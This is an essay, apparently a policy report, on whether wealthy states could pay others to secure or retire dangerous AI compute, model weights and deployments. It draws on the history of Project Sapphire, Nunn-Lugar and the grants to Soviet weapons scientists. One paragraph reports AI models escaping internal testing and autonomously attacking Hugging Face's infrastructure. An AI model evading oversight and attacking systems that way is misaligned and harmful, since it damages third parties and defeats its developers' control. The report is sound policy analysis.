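# Could wealthy states pay others to secure or retire dangerous AI capabilities?

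## What would it mean to pay another state to secure or retire an AI capability?

Since the early 1990s, wealthy states have paid others to give up, guard or convert nuclear material. In 1994 the United States airlifted almost 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can fuel a bomb, out of a metal plant in Kazakhstan and paid the plant for it, as Kassenova recounts in *Project Sapphire* (2022). Alongside the airlift, American officials gave the plant equipment to protect and account for nuclear material, and gave patrol vehicles to Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center. In late 2018 Nigeria switched its only working research reactor from HEU to low-enriched uranium, which can't be used directly in weapons. China, Norway, Britain, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency supported the switch.

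These are examples of a buyback, a conversion and security assistance. In each, the payer is the state or group that provides the money, and the holder is the state or firm that has the dangerous asset. In a buyback, the payer pays the holder to hand over or destroy the asset. A conversion leaves the asset or facility with the holder but changes it to serve a safer use. The Nigerian reactor, for example, continued to support research and teaching after it switched to LEU. In security assistance, the holder keeps the asset as it is, and the payer funds the guards, equipment and training that protect it.

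The available instruments depend a good deal on whether the holder wants to keep the capability. Kazakhstan's government had decided against a nuclear path, and the plant holding the uranium had gone months without paying its staff. The plant's director offered to sell the uranium to an American diplomat. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, it had sat unused since a Soviet submarine project ended in 1981. Nigeria wanted to keep its reactor, so a buyback of the whole facility would have made little sense. Instruments can also be combined. The Nigerian conversion included a removal, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency that works to reduce civilian use of HEU, describes how inspectors watched workers load the old fuel into a cask for a flight to China. Payment does not have to be in cash. Kassenova notes that part of Kazakhstan's compensation was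 help for medical facilities, and credits the operation with preparing the ground for decades of work under Nunn-Lugar, the American program that paid to secure and dismantle what the Soviet military had left behind.

### What a payer might pay for

In AI there are three candidates: compute, model weights and deployments.

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a tracker of chip ownership, converts other chips into this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second they can perform with the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

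AI chips are dangerous in large numbers because compute limits how large a model their holder can train and how many copies it can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens them to uranium in the nuclear age for roughly this reason, and says states should keep them away from terrorists and small pariah states. It proposes that governments monitor shipments, track inventories and build location checks into the chips. These measures mostly keep chips from reaching dangerous holders, so a buyback would be for dangerous holders that already have them.

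Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Weights take up little storage space. On its Kimi release page, the Chinese lab Moonshot puts its K3.1 Pro model in the "3T class", meaning about three trillion weights, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

That makes theft a worry even where the holder means no harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times account of security reviews at two leading American labs, which placed both at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that the same reviews placed both below level three. If labs with that much money fall short, a less wealthy lab abroad probably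 does too, though it may attract fewer spies.

A capability can also be misused, by its holder or by a thief. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown security holes in software. They add that several labs had tightened their systems because they could not rule out that a model might help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Such restrictions depend on the developer keeping the model's weights to itself, but the makers of open-weight models have chosen to let anyone download theirs.

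How much this matters depends partly on whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think it helps attackers more in the case of pathogens, which spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and of power grids and water systems, which run unpatched software for years. They think software with frequent updates, such as a web browser, is more resilient, but an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some reason to doubt this. The browser Firefox publishes some security fixes before users receive them, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

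A deployment is an AI model in use, with the systems and safeguards around it. It deserves separate treatment because the same weights can be fairly safe when a company runs them behind filters and human monitors, but dangerous when somebody else runs a copy without those safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) makes this point about downloadable models.

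A developer can also lose control of its own system during deployment. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the episode as an escape from internal testing. Only a year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had written that demonstrations of harmful agents were "impotent" and that the worry was about their successors. The incident happened at one of the richest labs in the world, so poverty or carelessness abroad can't fully explain failures of this kind. A wealthy state that pays others to secure their AI therefore has no guarantee that its own firms' practices are good enough to export.

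### How these assets differ from weapons material

Project Sapphire worked on a substance with some very convenient properties. Four of them bear on whether payment can work.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Compute | Model weights | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a payer count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Mostly, though smuggled chips escape the count | No; a hidden copy shows no sign | Public ones, yes; private ones, hardly |
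| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, given weights and compute |
| How fast can the holder replace it? | Slowly, and only with enriched supply | In months, if sellers will deliver | At once from a copy; otherwise in months, from open-weight rivals | In hours or days |
| Does it have a profitable civilian use? | A small one, which LEU mostly covers | A very large one | A large one | A large one |

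Uranium can be counted, but someone has to do the work. Kassenova suggests that poor Soviet bookkeeping may be one reason Moscow showed no interest in the Kazakh stock, since no precise figures for such sites existed. Once the American team arrived, it took four weeks to handle 2,200 kilograms of material and pack the HEU into more than 400 containers, which left little room for dispute about the amount.

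Chips come close to this, because their number can be estimated from financial reports, company disclosures and customs records. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. But smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. This uncertainty matters because a holder that hides chips from export controls could also hide them from a payer.

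Model weights differ from what states have paid others to surrender in the past because they can be copied. Once the uranium reached Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Kazakhstan no longer had it. A holder that gives a payer a copy of its weights can still keep the original, and watching the holder erase a disk does not rule out other copies.

The difference in replacement is less absolute, but chips can be replaced quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total ever sold eventually doubles at the same pace. So a holder that surrendered its entire stock and then kept buying in line with the worldwide trend would have as much compute again in about nine months. This assumes that the holder has the money, which a buyback supplies, and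 that sellers will deliver, which export controls could prevent.

An asset's civilian use sets its price. The Kazakh uranium earned its holder nothing, so almost any payment was better than keeping it. A data center earns rent every day, and a payer would have to outbid that income for as long as the chips stayed useful. But civilian use also makes it possible to convert an asset instead of retiring it. Operators of research reactors wanted neutrons and had no particular attachment to weapons-usable fuel, so a substitute that delivered them was enough. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* reports that the program has converted 104 research reactors or verified them as shut down. Conversion can stall, though, when a suitable substitute has yet to be invented. The same paper reports that many of the reactors still running on HEU have designs or performance needs that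 no approved LEU fuel can meet, and engineers are still developing and testing new fuels for them.

### Who has what in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the strongest publicly available model on that index was Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached all these scores sooner with models they keep private. Open-weight models trail further in hacking, by six to seven months on Epoch AI's measure. Compute is distributed far more unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States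 and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. One of China's showpiece sites, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In 1994 a rich state bought leftovers from a struggling one, but AI capabilities are distributed differently. The most obvious payer already has most of the hardware and the strongest models, and the second-largest holder of compute is a great power that regards AI as a source of national strength. Less than a fifth of the compute is anywhere else. Even there, the host state may have no right to sell the chips. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and such firms commonly build abroad. Many labs also rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of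 what they use, so a payer that wanted to reduce a similar lab's capacity might have to deal with the company that owns the chips.

### What a successful payment must do

A payment succeeds if it removes a danger that would otherwise have persisted, at a bearable cost, without creating more of that danger. A little notation helps to keep these conditions apart. Let H be the harm to expect over some period if nobody pays, R the harm that remains to be expected after the payment, N any new harm that the payment itself brings about, and C its cost, all in the same units. Then the payment is worth making when

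H − R − N > C.

H is the baseline, an estimate of what the holder would have done without the money, which nobody can observe. For Project Sapphire, the baseline looks bad on any reasonable reading. The uranium was enough for some 20 bombs and sat behind little protection in a nearly bankrupt plant, and states with nuclear ambitions had shown an interest in Kazakhstan's facilities. It might still have been safe enough without the deal, since Kazakhstan was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open its sites to international inspectors. R was close to zero because the uranium left the country and had no copies. N may even have been negative, because nobody at the plant was going to make more submarine fuel, and Kassenova reports that Kazakh officials afterwards told the Americans about other hazards, including spent fuel containing tons of plutonium.

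AI assets complicate each term. If the holder keeps a secret copy of the weights, R stays almost as high as H. A chip buyback can raise N if the holder spends the proceeds on newer chips. Security assistance can also raise N if free guards and equipment let the holder spend its own money on training a stronger model. N also includes moral hazard, the tendency of a payment to encourage the behaviour it was supposed to end, and extortion, where someone threatens harm, or withholds cooperation already promised, to get paid.

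H is the easiest term to overestimate. It should include only the harm that would disappear along with this holder's asset, and the same AI capability soon appears elsewhere. Some dangers are specific to the holder, such as a developer losing control of a badly supervised system inside its own network. Misuse by outsiders is less tied to one holder, because open-weight models have recently matched the scores of leading closed models within about three to six months. If a payer takes a year to negotiate the withdrawal of one firm's model, anyone may be able to download a better one by the time the deal is signed.

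## What did the Nunn-Lugar program achieve, and where did it fail?

The Soviet Union broke apart in late 1991, leaving about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, as well as some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. US Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, wrote a bill to help the new governments guard and destroy these weapons. The Senate passed it 86 to 8. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later wanted to abolish the program, even senators who disliked foreign aid saw its value. The law provided no new money, but it let the Pentagon move $400 million from its operations and maintenance budget to what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program.

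### How the payments worked

Very little of the money went as cash to those who held the weapons. The Pentagon hired contractors, mostly American, who built disposal plants, cut up missiles and delivered cranes, railcars and training. Equipment is harder for officials to steal than cash, though they can still misuse it.

Umbrella agreements between governments set the general terms, and Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the Russian one in June 1992. Russia agreed not to tax the aid and to accept liability for accidents the work caused. Without that liability protection, few firms would have handled nerve agent or missile fuel there. The Pentagon's implementing agreements with particular ministries then listed the goods it would supply for each kind of work and the most it would spend. The U.S. president also had to certify that each recipient was committed to steps such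 as putting substantial resources of its own into the work and forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs.

The Pentagon could audit how Russia used the aid, but only with 30 days' written notice, at most three times a year and at no more than two sites at once, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002). When the two governments renewed the umbrella agreement in 1999, they left the audit procedures for later negotiation. American officials didn't arrange those talks until July 2002, and for three years nobody inspected the equipment supplied for dismantling missiles.

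### What it destroyed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Pentagon that ran the program, published a running tally of results. The figures below come from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022), which reproduces most of that tally.

| | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
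|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| Chemical agent (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |

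With the program's help, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up every warhead on their soil, though Ukraine did so in return for security assurances that Russia later broke. The program also found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

In the table, a deactivated warhead is one that was taken off its missile or bomber. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, without American observers. The chemical weapons figure is about a tenth of the stockpile, and the target was only a seventh. Most of that work depended on one plant at Shchuchye, which opened in 2009 after more than a decade of preparation, according to the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* published by Lugar's office. In 1999 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that American efforts to reduce Russia's arsenals might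 cost more and achieve less than planned.

Russia had already promised in the START arms treaty to scrap many of these missiles and submarines, so American money partly went toward getting the work done sooner and with an inspector present. How much difference the money made depends on whether Russia would have kept its promise on time in the 1990s with an empty treasury, which seems doubtful.

Congress appropriated $5.1 billion for the Pentagon's program from 1992 to 2003, for work in a dozen countries, as the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) reports. It authorized another $508 million for 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. If annual spending was $400 million to $500 million in the years between, the Pentagon's total for the two decades was roughly $9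 billion.

### Guarding nuclear material

The scorecard leaves out a second program, run by the Energy Department, that paid to physically protect and account for the plutonium and uranium Russia kept. Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and others began it as joint projects between American and Russian laboratories, because security at many Russian sites was very poor. The work included inventories careful enough to reveal a missing kilogram.

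This was purely security assistance, and it cost nearly as much as the dismantling. In 2012 Congress authorized about $450 million for the Energy Department's nonproliferation work in Russia. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, joint security work by the United States and Russia covered nearly 150 sites in dozens of countries.

The value of that coverage is harder to judge. In a February 2007 audit listed by the National Academies, GAO called the long-term upkeep of the American-funded improvements uncertain. It asked the department to revise how it measured progress in securing buildings, and to track whether Russia would have a system it could sustain by 2013. A payer can count the buildings where it has installed alarms much more easily than it can tell whether anybody will repair the alarms in ten years. Cooperation broke down in 2014, the year after the deadline.

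### Seventeen years at Semipalatinsk

The program's most instructive success, and one of its slowest, was securing plutonium at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests. A full nuclear explosion mixes its leftover plutonium into tons of rock, where it is of little use to a thief. But some experiments used only small explosions, and some bombs failed to go off. These left plutonium in tunnels, shallow holes and steel chambers, in a form that somebody could dig up and reuse. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) gives the official American estimate of the amount as about a dozen bombs' worth.

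The United States had already paid to close the site. A $6 million project that began in 1993 sealed 181 tunnels and 13 shafts, the 194 on the scorecard. The project was meant to prevent further testing, and American officials could go only 50 meters into a tunnel, so it did nothing about the plutonium. Meanwhile local people, some of whom had helped dig the tunnels, were breaking in to strip out copper cable and steel rails. In 2003 a Kazakh scientist reported that they had breached more than 70 percent of the tunnels at Degelen Mountain, the main underground site, but the scorecard continued to list all of the tunnels as sealed.

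Hecker, newly retired from Los Alamos, visited the site in Kazakhstan in April 1998. He found an unguarded gate and miles of trenches that only heavy machinery could have dug, where he had expected men on camels pulling at cables. Only Russia knew where the plutonium was, and Russian officials didn't want to return, partly because Kazakhstan might ask them to pay for a clean-up. Hecker brought photographs of the trenches to the director of a Russian weapons laboratory, whom he had known for years. The next day the director introduced him to two scientists who had worked at the site.

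In June 1999 the three sides divided the job. The United States would pay, Russia would supply scientists and information, and Kazakhstan would issue permits and do the fieldwork. One dispute arose because the Americans wanted to confirm with a spectrometer that plutonium was present, but the reading could also reveal the exact mix of isotopes in Russian bombs, which was secret. The scientists agreed that the Americans would look at the instrument just long enough to confirm the plutonium and then erase the reading.

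Crews began covering the shallow holes with concrete in August 2000 and stopped for the winter a few months later. When they returned, the United States had suspended the funding. The umbrella agreement with Kazakhstan had lapsed, and the new Bush administration was reviewing the whole program. Kazakhstan's parliament did not approve a new agreement until mid-2002, in part because some members feared that the 41 subcontractors would use it to avoid tax on unrelated business. During the gap, the unfinished concrete showed scavengers where the holes were, and they broke into some of them. American officials suspected that the scavengers were the previous year's construction crews. Luckily, Russian scientists had made a rough inventory before the work started, and a later survey showed that nobody had removed plutonium.

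The crews finished that cover in 2003. Russia disclosed the remaining locations a few at a time, as each job went well and its officials grew less worried about spying. They did not reveal until 2005 that the mountain still held about 100 kilograms of recoverable plutonium, along with weapon components from which a bomb-maker would have learned a lot. Russia took some of the components back, and the crews pumped cement into the chambers and tunnels. The work ended in October 2012 and cost $150 million, or just over $12 million for each bomb's worth of plutonium, which seems cheap for what it prevented.

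The work isn't quite finished, though. The United States paid for fences, cameras and 500 sensors around the mountain. The first sensors, from the American firm Raytheon, broke in their first winter, and the Kazakhs replaced them with Russian equipment at half the price. Harrell and Hoffman doubt that Kazakhstan will keep replacing them indefinitely. American officials answer that, with the cement as a barrier, basic monitoring is enough.

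### A plant without fuel and a plant without land

Russia had to drain its liquid-fueled missiles before it could scrap them, and it asked for help disposing of 30,000 metric tons of a toxic fuel called heptyl. In 1995 the Pentagon hired the American firm Thiokol to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk that would turn the heptyl into commercial products. In early 2002, when the plant was nearly ready, Russian officials admitted that the fuel had gone into space rockets.

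Heptyl was a nuisance when the two governments made their plan, because launches of rockets that used it had fallen from 34 in 1990 to 20 in 1992 and Russia's storage tanks were filling up. Then the launch business recovered, helped by a 1993 agreement in which the United States let Russia compete for commercial customers. Russia had stopped making new heptyl, so there was now demand for the missile fuel. Between 1995 and June 2002, Russia launched 102 rockets that burned 12,500 tons of heptyl.

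The Department of Defense Inspector General traced the loss to the agreements, which did not require Russia to deliver any fuel, provided no remedy if it failed to, and did not let Americans inspect the storage tanks. Russia's defense ministry owned the fuel and was selling it. The Pentagon's partner was the Russian space agency, whose project manager said he learned of the sales only in December 2001. American auditors had visited, but they matched serial numbers on the shipping containers and relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. The plant for the fuel and a related one for oxidizer cost $95.5 million.

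Russia did get rid of much of the fuel, so the Krasnoyarsk failure was more a waste of money than a danger. In the earlier formula, the payment added to C without lowering R, because the harm was disappearing anyway once the fuel had a civilian market.

Local opposition helped defeat the Pentagon's plan to burn the solid fuel from 916 rocket motors in a closed plant. In April 1997 the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to build the plant in the city of Perm. That month a Russian defense ministry official warned that residents would block it and that Moscow probably couldn't overrule them. Residents voted it down in December. The project moved to Votkinsk, where residents also protested. American contractors spent $55 million over two years on design and site preparation while Russian officials were still reviewing the feasibility study. In January 2003 Russia reported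 that it could not provide the land. The Pentagon had by then spent $99.7 million. Its auditors could find no evidence that anyone had formally asked Russia for the land, and the project files that a previous manager kept on a laptop had been erased.

The reforms that followed were probably the most useful result of either plant. DTRA split large projects into phases so that it could stop if a permit or land was not granted. American and Russian officials began to meet twice a year to review projects that relied on unwritten promises. For the rocket motors, DTRA proposed paying Russia a fixed fee for each motor after it was burned, which would have moved the risk of failure from the payer to the holder. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) credits the Pentagon with better management since 2003 but concludes that it could never fully remove the risk of relying on the recipient's cooperation.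 The two failures cost almost $200 million, about 4 percent of what Congress had appropriated by then.

### Russia leaves

In October 2012 Russia declined to renew the umbrella agreement, saying that the American proposal did not match its ideas about "on what basis further cooperation should be built." Money was surely part of the reason. Oil revenue had greatly improved Russia's finances since the 1990s, and a government that can pay its own way has less reason to accept foreign auditors and one-sided liability terms. Nunn said at the time, in the *Nunn Statement on the Future of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, that he expected any changes to strengthen the partnership.

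The United States and Russia scaled back the program in June 2013. Three days before the old agreement expired, they moved the remaining work under a multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. Most of the nuclear security work could continue, but joint work on missiles, bombers and chemical weapons ended, and Russia took over its cost. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two countries suspended cooperation inside Russia, and American law now restricts resuming it. For a while they still worked together to remove highly enriched uranium from other countries, including Uzbekistan and Georgia.

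The program continued by working in other countries. Congress had allowed it to work outside the former Soviet Union since 2004, and it now helps more than 30 countries. It destroyed chemical weapons from Albania, Libya and Syria, and it pays for border security and for laboratories that detect dangerous diseases. But in 2014 Russia seized two laboratories that the program had upgraded in Ukraine, and Russia has since accused Ukraine of using American help to develop biological weapons, an accusation that misrepresents ordinary biosafety work.

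### Did the aid pay for other weapons?

Critics argued from early on that American spending on dismantling let Russia spend its own money on something worse. The Cato Institute claimed that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget, freeing resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. Waller (1996), in *Clinton's Strategic Failures In Russia*, described Russia spending its scarce money on new missiles, submarines and a stealth bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *The Purposes of Russian Aid* cited reports that American funds had supported nuclear modernization, though the foundation still wanted the dismantling aid to continue.

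Suppose the payer spends A on a job, and the holder would otherwise have spent a share f of that sum on the same job. The aid then frees fA for other purposes and buys (1 − f)A of additional disarmament. A critic who thinks the aid paid for the war in Chechnya has to assume that Russia would have scrapped the weapons at its own expense (f = 1), while anyone who credits the program with every missile on the scorecard has to assume that Russia would have scrapped none of them (f = 0). The true value lies somewhere between and probably changed over time.

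In the early years f looks low. Russia's fuel tanks were full and it was asking for help to meet its treaty obligations. The few Russian soldiers left at Semipalatinsk in 1995 had no ammunition or fuel. Waller's evidence also weakens the critics' case, because a government that put new missiles ahead of everything else would probably not have spent its own money dismantling old ones. The Cato Institute complained that the program had done very little and hadn't had the chance to waste much money, in which case it can't have freed much money either.

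The critics have a stronger case with Krasnoyarsk, where the United States spent at least $41.7 million on moving and storing rocket fuel that Russia's defense ministry then sold. A 2002 amendment let the Pentagon audit the proceeds of its aid, but most of the fuel was gone by then. The critics also have a stronger case for the program's later years. Russia took over the missile and chemical work in 2013, paid for it itself, and finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2017, so some of what the United States spent there shortly before 2013 had probably replaced Russian money. The objection therefore seems weak for the 1990s and fairly strong by the end, which suggests that a payer should reduce its share as the holder grows richer.

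### What made it possible

ExchangeMonitor's *Former Lawmakers Urge Cooperation With Russia To Control Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reports that Ashton Carter, who helped design the program and later became defense secretary, called the Soviet collapse the first disintegration of a nuclear state. The United States was rich, while the post-Soviet states were too poor to guard or scrap their weapons and had far more than they wanted. Both sides feared that a third party would steal some. The program's funding was small compared with the American defense budget and had support from both parties in Congress. Laboratory scientists who had got to know one another after the Cold War could settle issues on which their governments had stalled.

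The program inside Russia ended after the country's poverty ended and then political goodwill faded. The large holders of AI compute are unlikely to ask for help as Russia did in 1992. Fear of theft is more likely to recur as a motive. A government or firm that has spent heavily on a model has reason to protect its weights from theft, and might accept help if it trusted the helper not to inspect them. At Semipalatinsk, Russian officials took about six years after the 1999 agreement to trust the Americans not to examine the composition of old bombs.

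## Did paying weapons scientists keep their skills from spreading?

A weapons designer who emigrates takes the knowledge along, so Western governments also paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay where they were and do peaceful work. By the mid-1990s many research institutes received only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), and a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, often paid months late. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

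### Two science centers and an American program

Germany proposed an international fund for these scientists in 1991. In November 1992 the United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Members of the Russian parliament objected that diplomatic status would let the center's foreign staff spy with impunity, and that its auditors would get into sensitive sites. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament before it ratified the agreement, so the four parties opened the center in March 1994 under a temporary protocol. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine set up a sister center in Kyiv, which began funding research in 1995.

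The two centers worked in much the same way. A team of scientists proposed a peaceful project, such as an anticancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Their government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. American officials then checked it for military uses, and once turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites because it could also have launched several warheads. If a donor agreed to fund the project, the center deposited the scientists' pay directly into their bank accounts, and their institute got at most 10 percent of the project's cost for overhead. In a 2001 audit, GAO put the average payment for a senior scientist at $20 to $22 a day, tax-free. The average wage was then about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

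By 2010 the Moscow center had awarded more than $850 million and funded about 76,000 scientists, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. That is about $11,000 per scientist, including equipment and travel. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) puts the Kyiv center's total at more than $470 million for nearly 2,400 projects over three decades.

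The US Energy Department started its own program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. The program aimed to create permanent private-sector jobs, so the department eventually required every project to have an American partner company that matched the government's money. It sent payments through the science centers and other intermediaries to avoid foreign tax. The department reported that by April 2007 it had supplemented the salaries of 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term jobs.

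The grants paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 2000 three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects at the centers worked on them for four and a half months or less, and auditors had no right to track what they did for the rest of the year. The grants did not reach some of the most worrying people, because four biological institutes under Russia's Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal. Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, notes that some facilities in the Energy Department's program also supplied expertise for the reactor Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. This led some members of Congress to ask whether the program was indirectly helping Iran.

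### What the scientists said they would do

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, examined whether Western grants changed scientists' willingness to work for rogue states. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a 2004 lecture in which Ball reported that 21 percent of the scientists said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work. The share was 12 percent among scientists with a Western grant and 25 percent among the rest. Half the sample held grants, so those two rates imply 18 or 19 percent overall, and the figures probably rest on slightly different sets of answers. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

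The Moscow center spent $11,000 per scientist, so if the grants caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points, it spent about $86,000 for each scientist it dissuaded. That would be a bargain if those scientists would otherwise have gone to North Korea, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

One problem is that grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who win Western grants probably have more Western contacts and better prospects at home, so they may have been less tempted to begin with. Unsuccessful applicants would be a fairer comparison, since they also wanted Western money, but Ball's 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. The State Department's science center program also funded the survey, so grant holders who knew this had a reason to give reassuring answers. And the nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, which employed the people who designed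 bombs. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not work at those institutes.

Scientists who would consider a move may also never make one. Science center officials estimated that the Soviet Union left behind 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, a fifth of whom would be 6,000 to 15,000 people. Yet *Looking out, looking in* (Weiner 2009) reports almost no documented cases of former Soviet experts selling their knowledge, though it adds that some may have gone unreported. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) describes one suspect, Danilenko, who spent three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute. He denies helping Iran's nuclear program and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

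The grants can't explain all of this restraint. In 2000 only about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the centers. Most scientists therefore didn't receive that money and, as far as anyone knows, still stayed away from Iran and North Korea. Many found other work, and thousands of Russian scientists and technicians emigrated or changed careers during the 1990s. Ball also found a strong sense of duty among the respondents, most of whom favored controls on weapons researchers working abroad.

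The question about moving also did not cover skills that spread without anyone moving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point out that by the late 1990s skills were increasingly spreading through teaching, as institutions in the former Soviet Union trained foreign specialists in weapons and missile technology. In July 1998 the Russian government shut down one such program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. A professor could have taught there while receiving a Western grant.

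### Who actually got the money

GAO auditors obtained complete payment records for 97 of the Energy Department's 929 projects (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2007). Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472, or 54 percent, had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $2,900 each on average, compared with about $5,000 for those who had. The department's rule was that at least 60 percent of the people on a project should have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet it.

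The auditors picked the projects by judgment rather than at random, so the 54 percent may not hold for the whole program. It may also be too high, because it comes from forms the scientists filled in themselves. The Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly resisted that requirement, so some weapons experts may not have reported their experience. But 15 percent of those paid were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union dissolved.

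The department had little means of checking participants' backgrounds. American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask about these, and the Russian government refused to supply résumés. The participants also changed after projects were approved. One project to look for new bioactive compounds proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152. Another, to build straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the list the department had reviewed. The department's job figures were also unreliable. It counted 350 new jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there told the auditors that they had employed 160 people, mostly part-time.

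The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations but rejected the main one, that it should reassess whether the program was still needed. It said it had already done so and that the result justified continuing. GAO answered that those reviews, from 2004 and 2006, covered all of the department's work with weapons scientists and predated the end of a companion program in Russia's closed nuclear cities. Senior officials at the Livermore laboratory defended paying younger scientists by saying that expertise passes from one generation to the next. It does, but that reasoning would justify continuing the program indefinitely.

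More damagingly, officials at ten former weapons institutes said the American money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or other Western countries. Weiner attributes the programs' troubles partly to the agencies that ran them, which shaped the work to fit their own interests. The Energy Department's expansion into Libya looks like an example, since 97 percent of the money it had spent on projects there by May 2007 went to its own laboratories for management and oversight.

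### From Moscow to Astana

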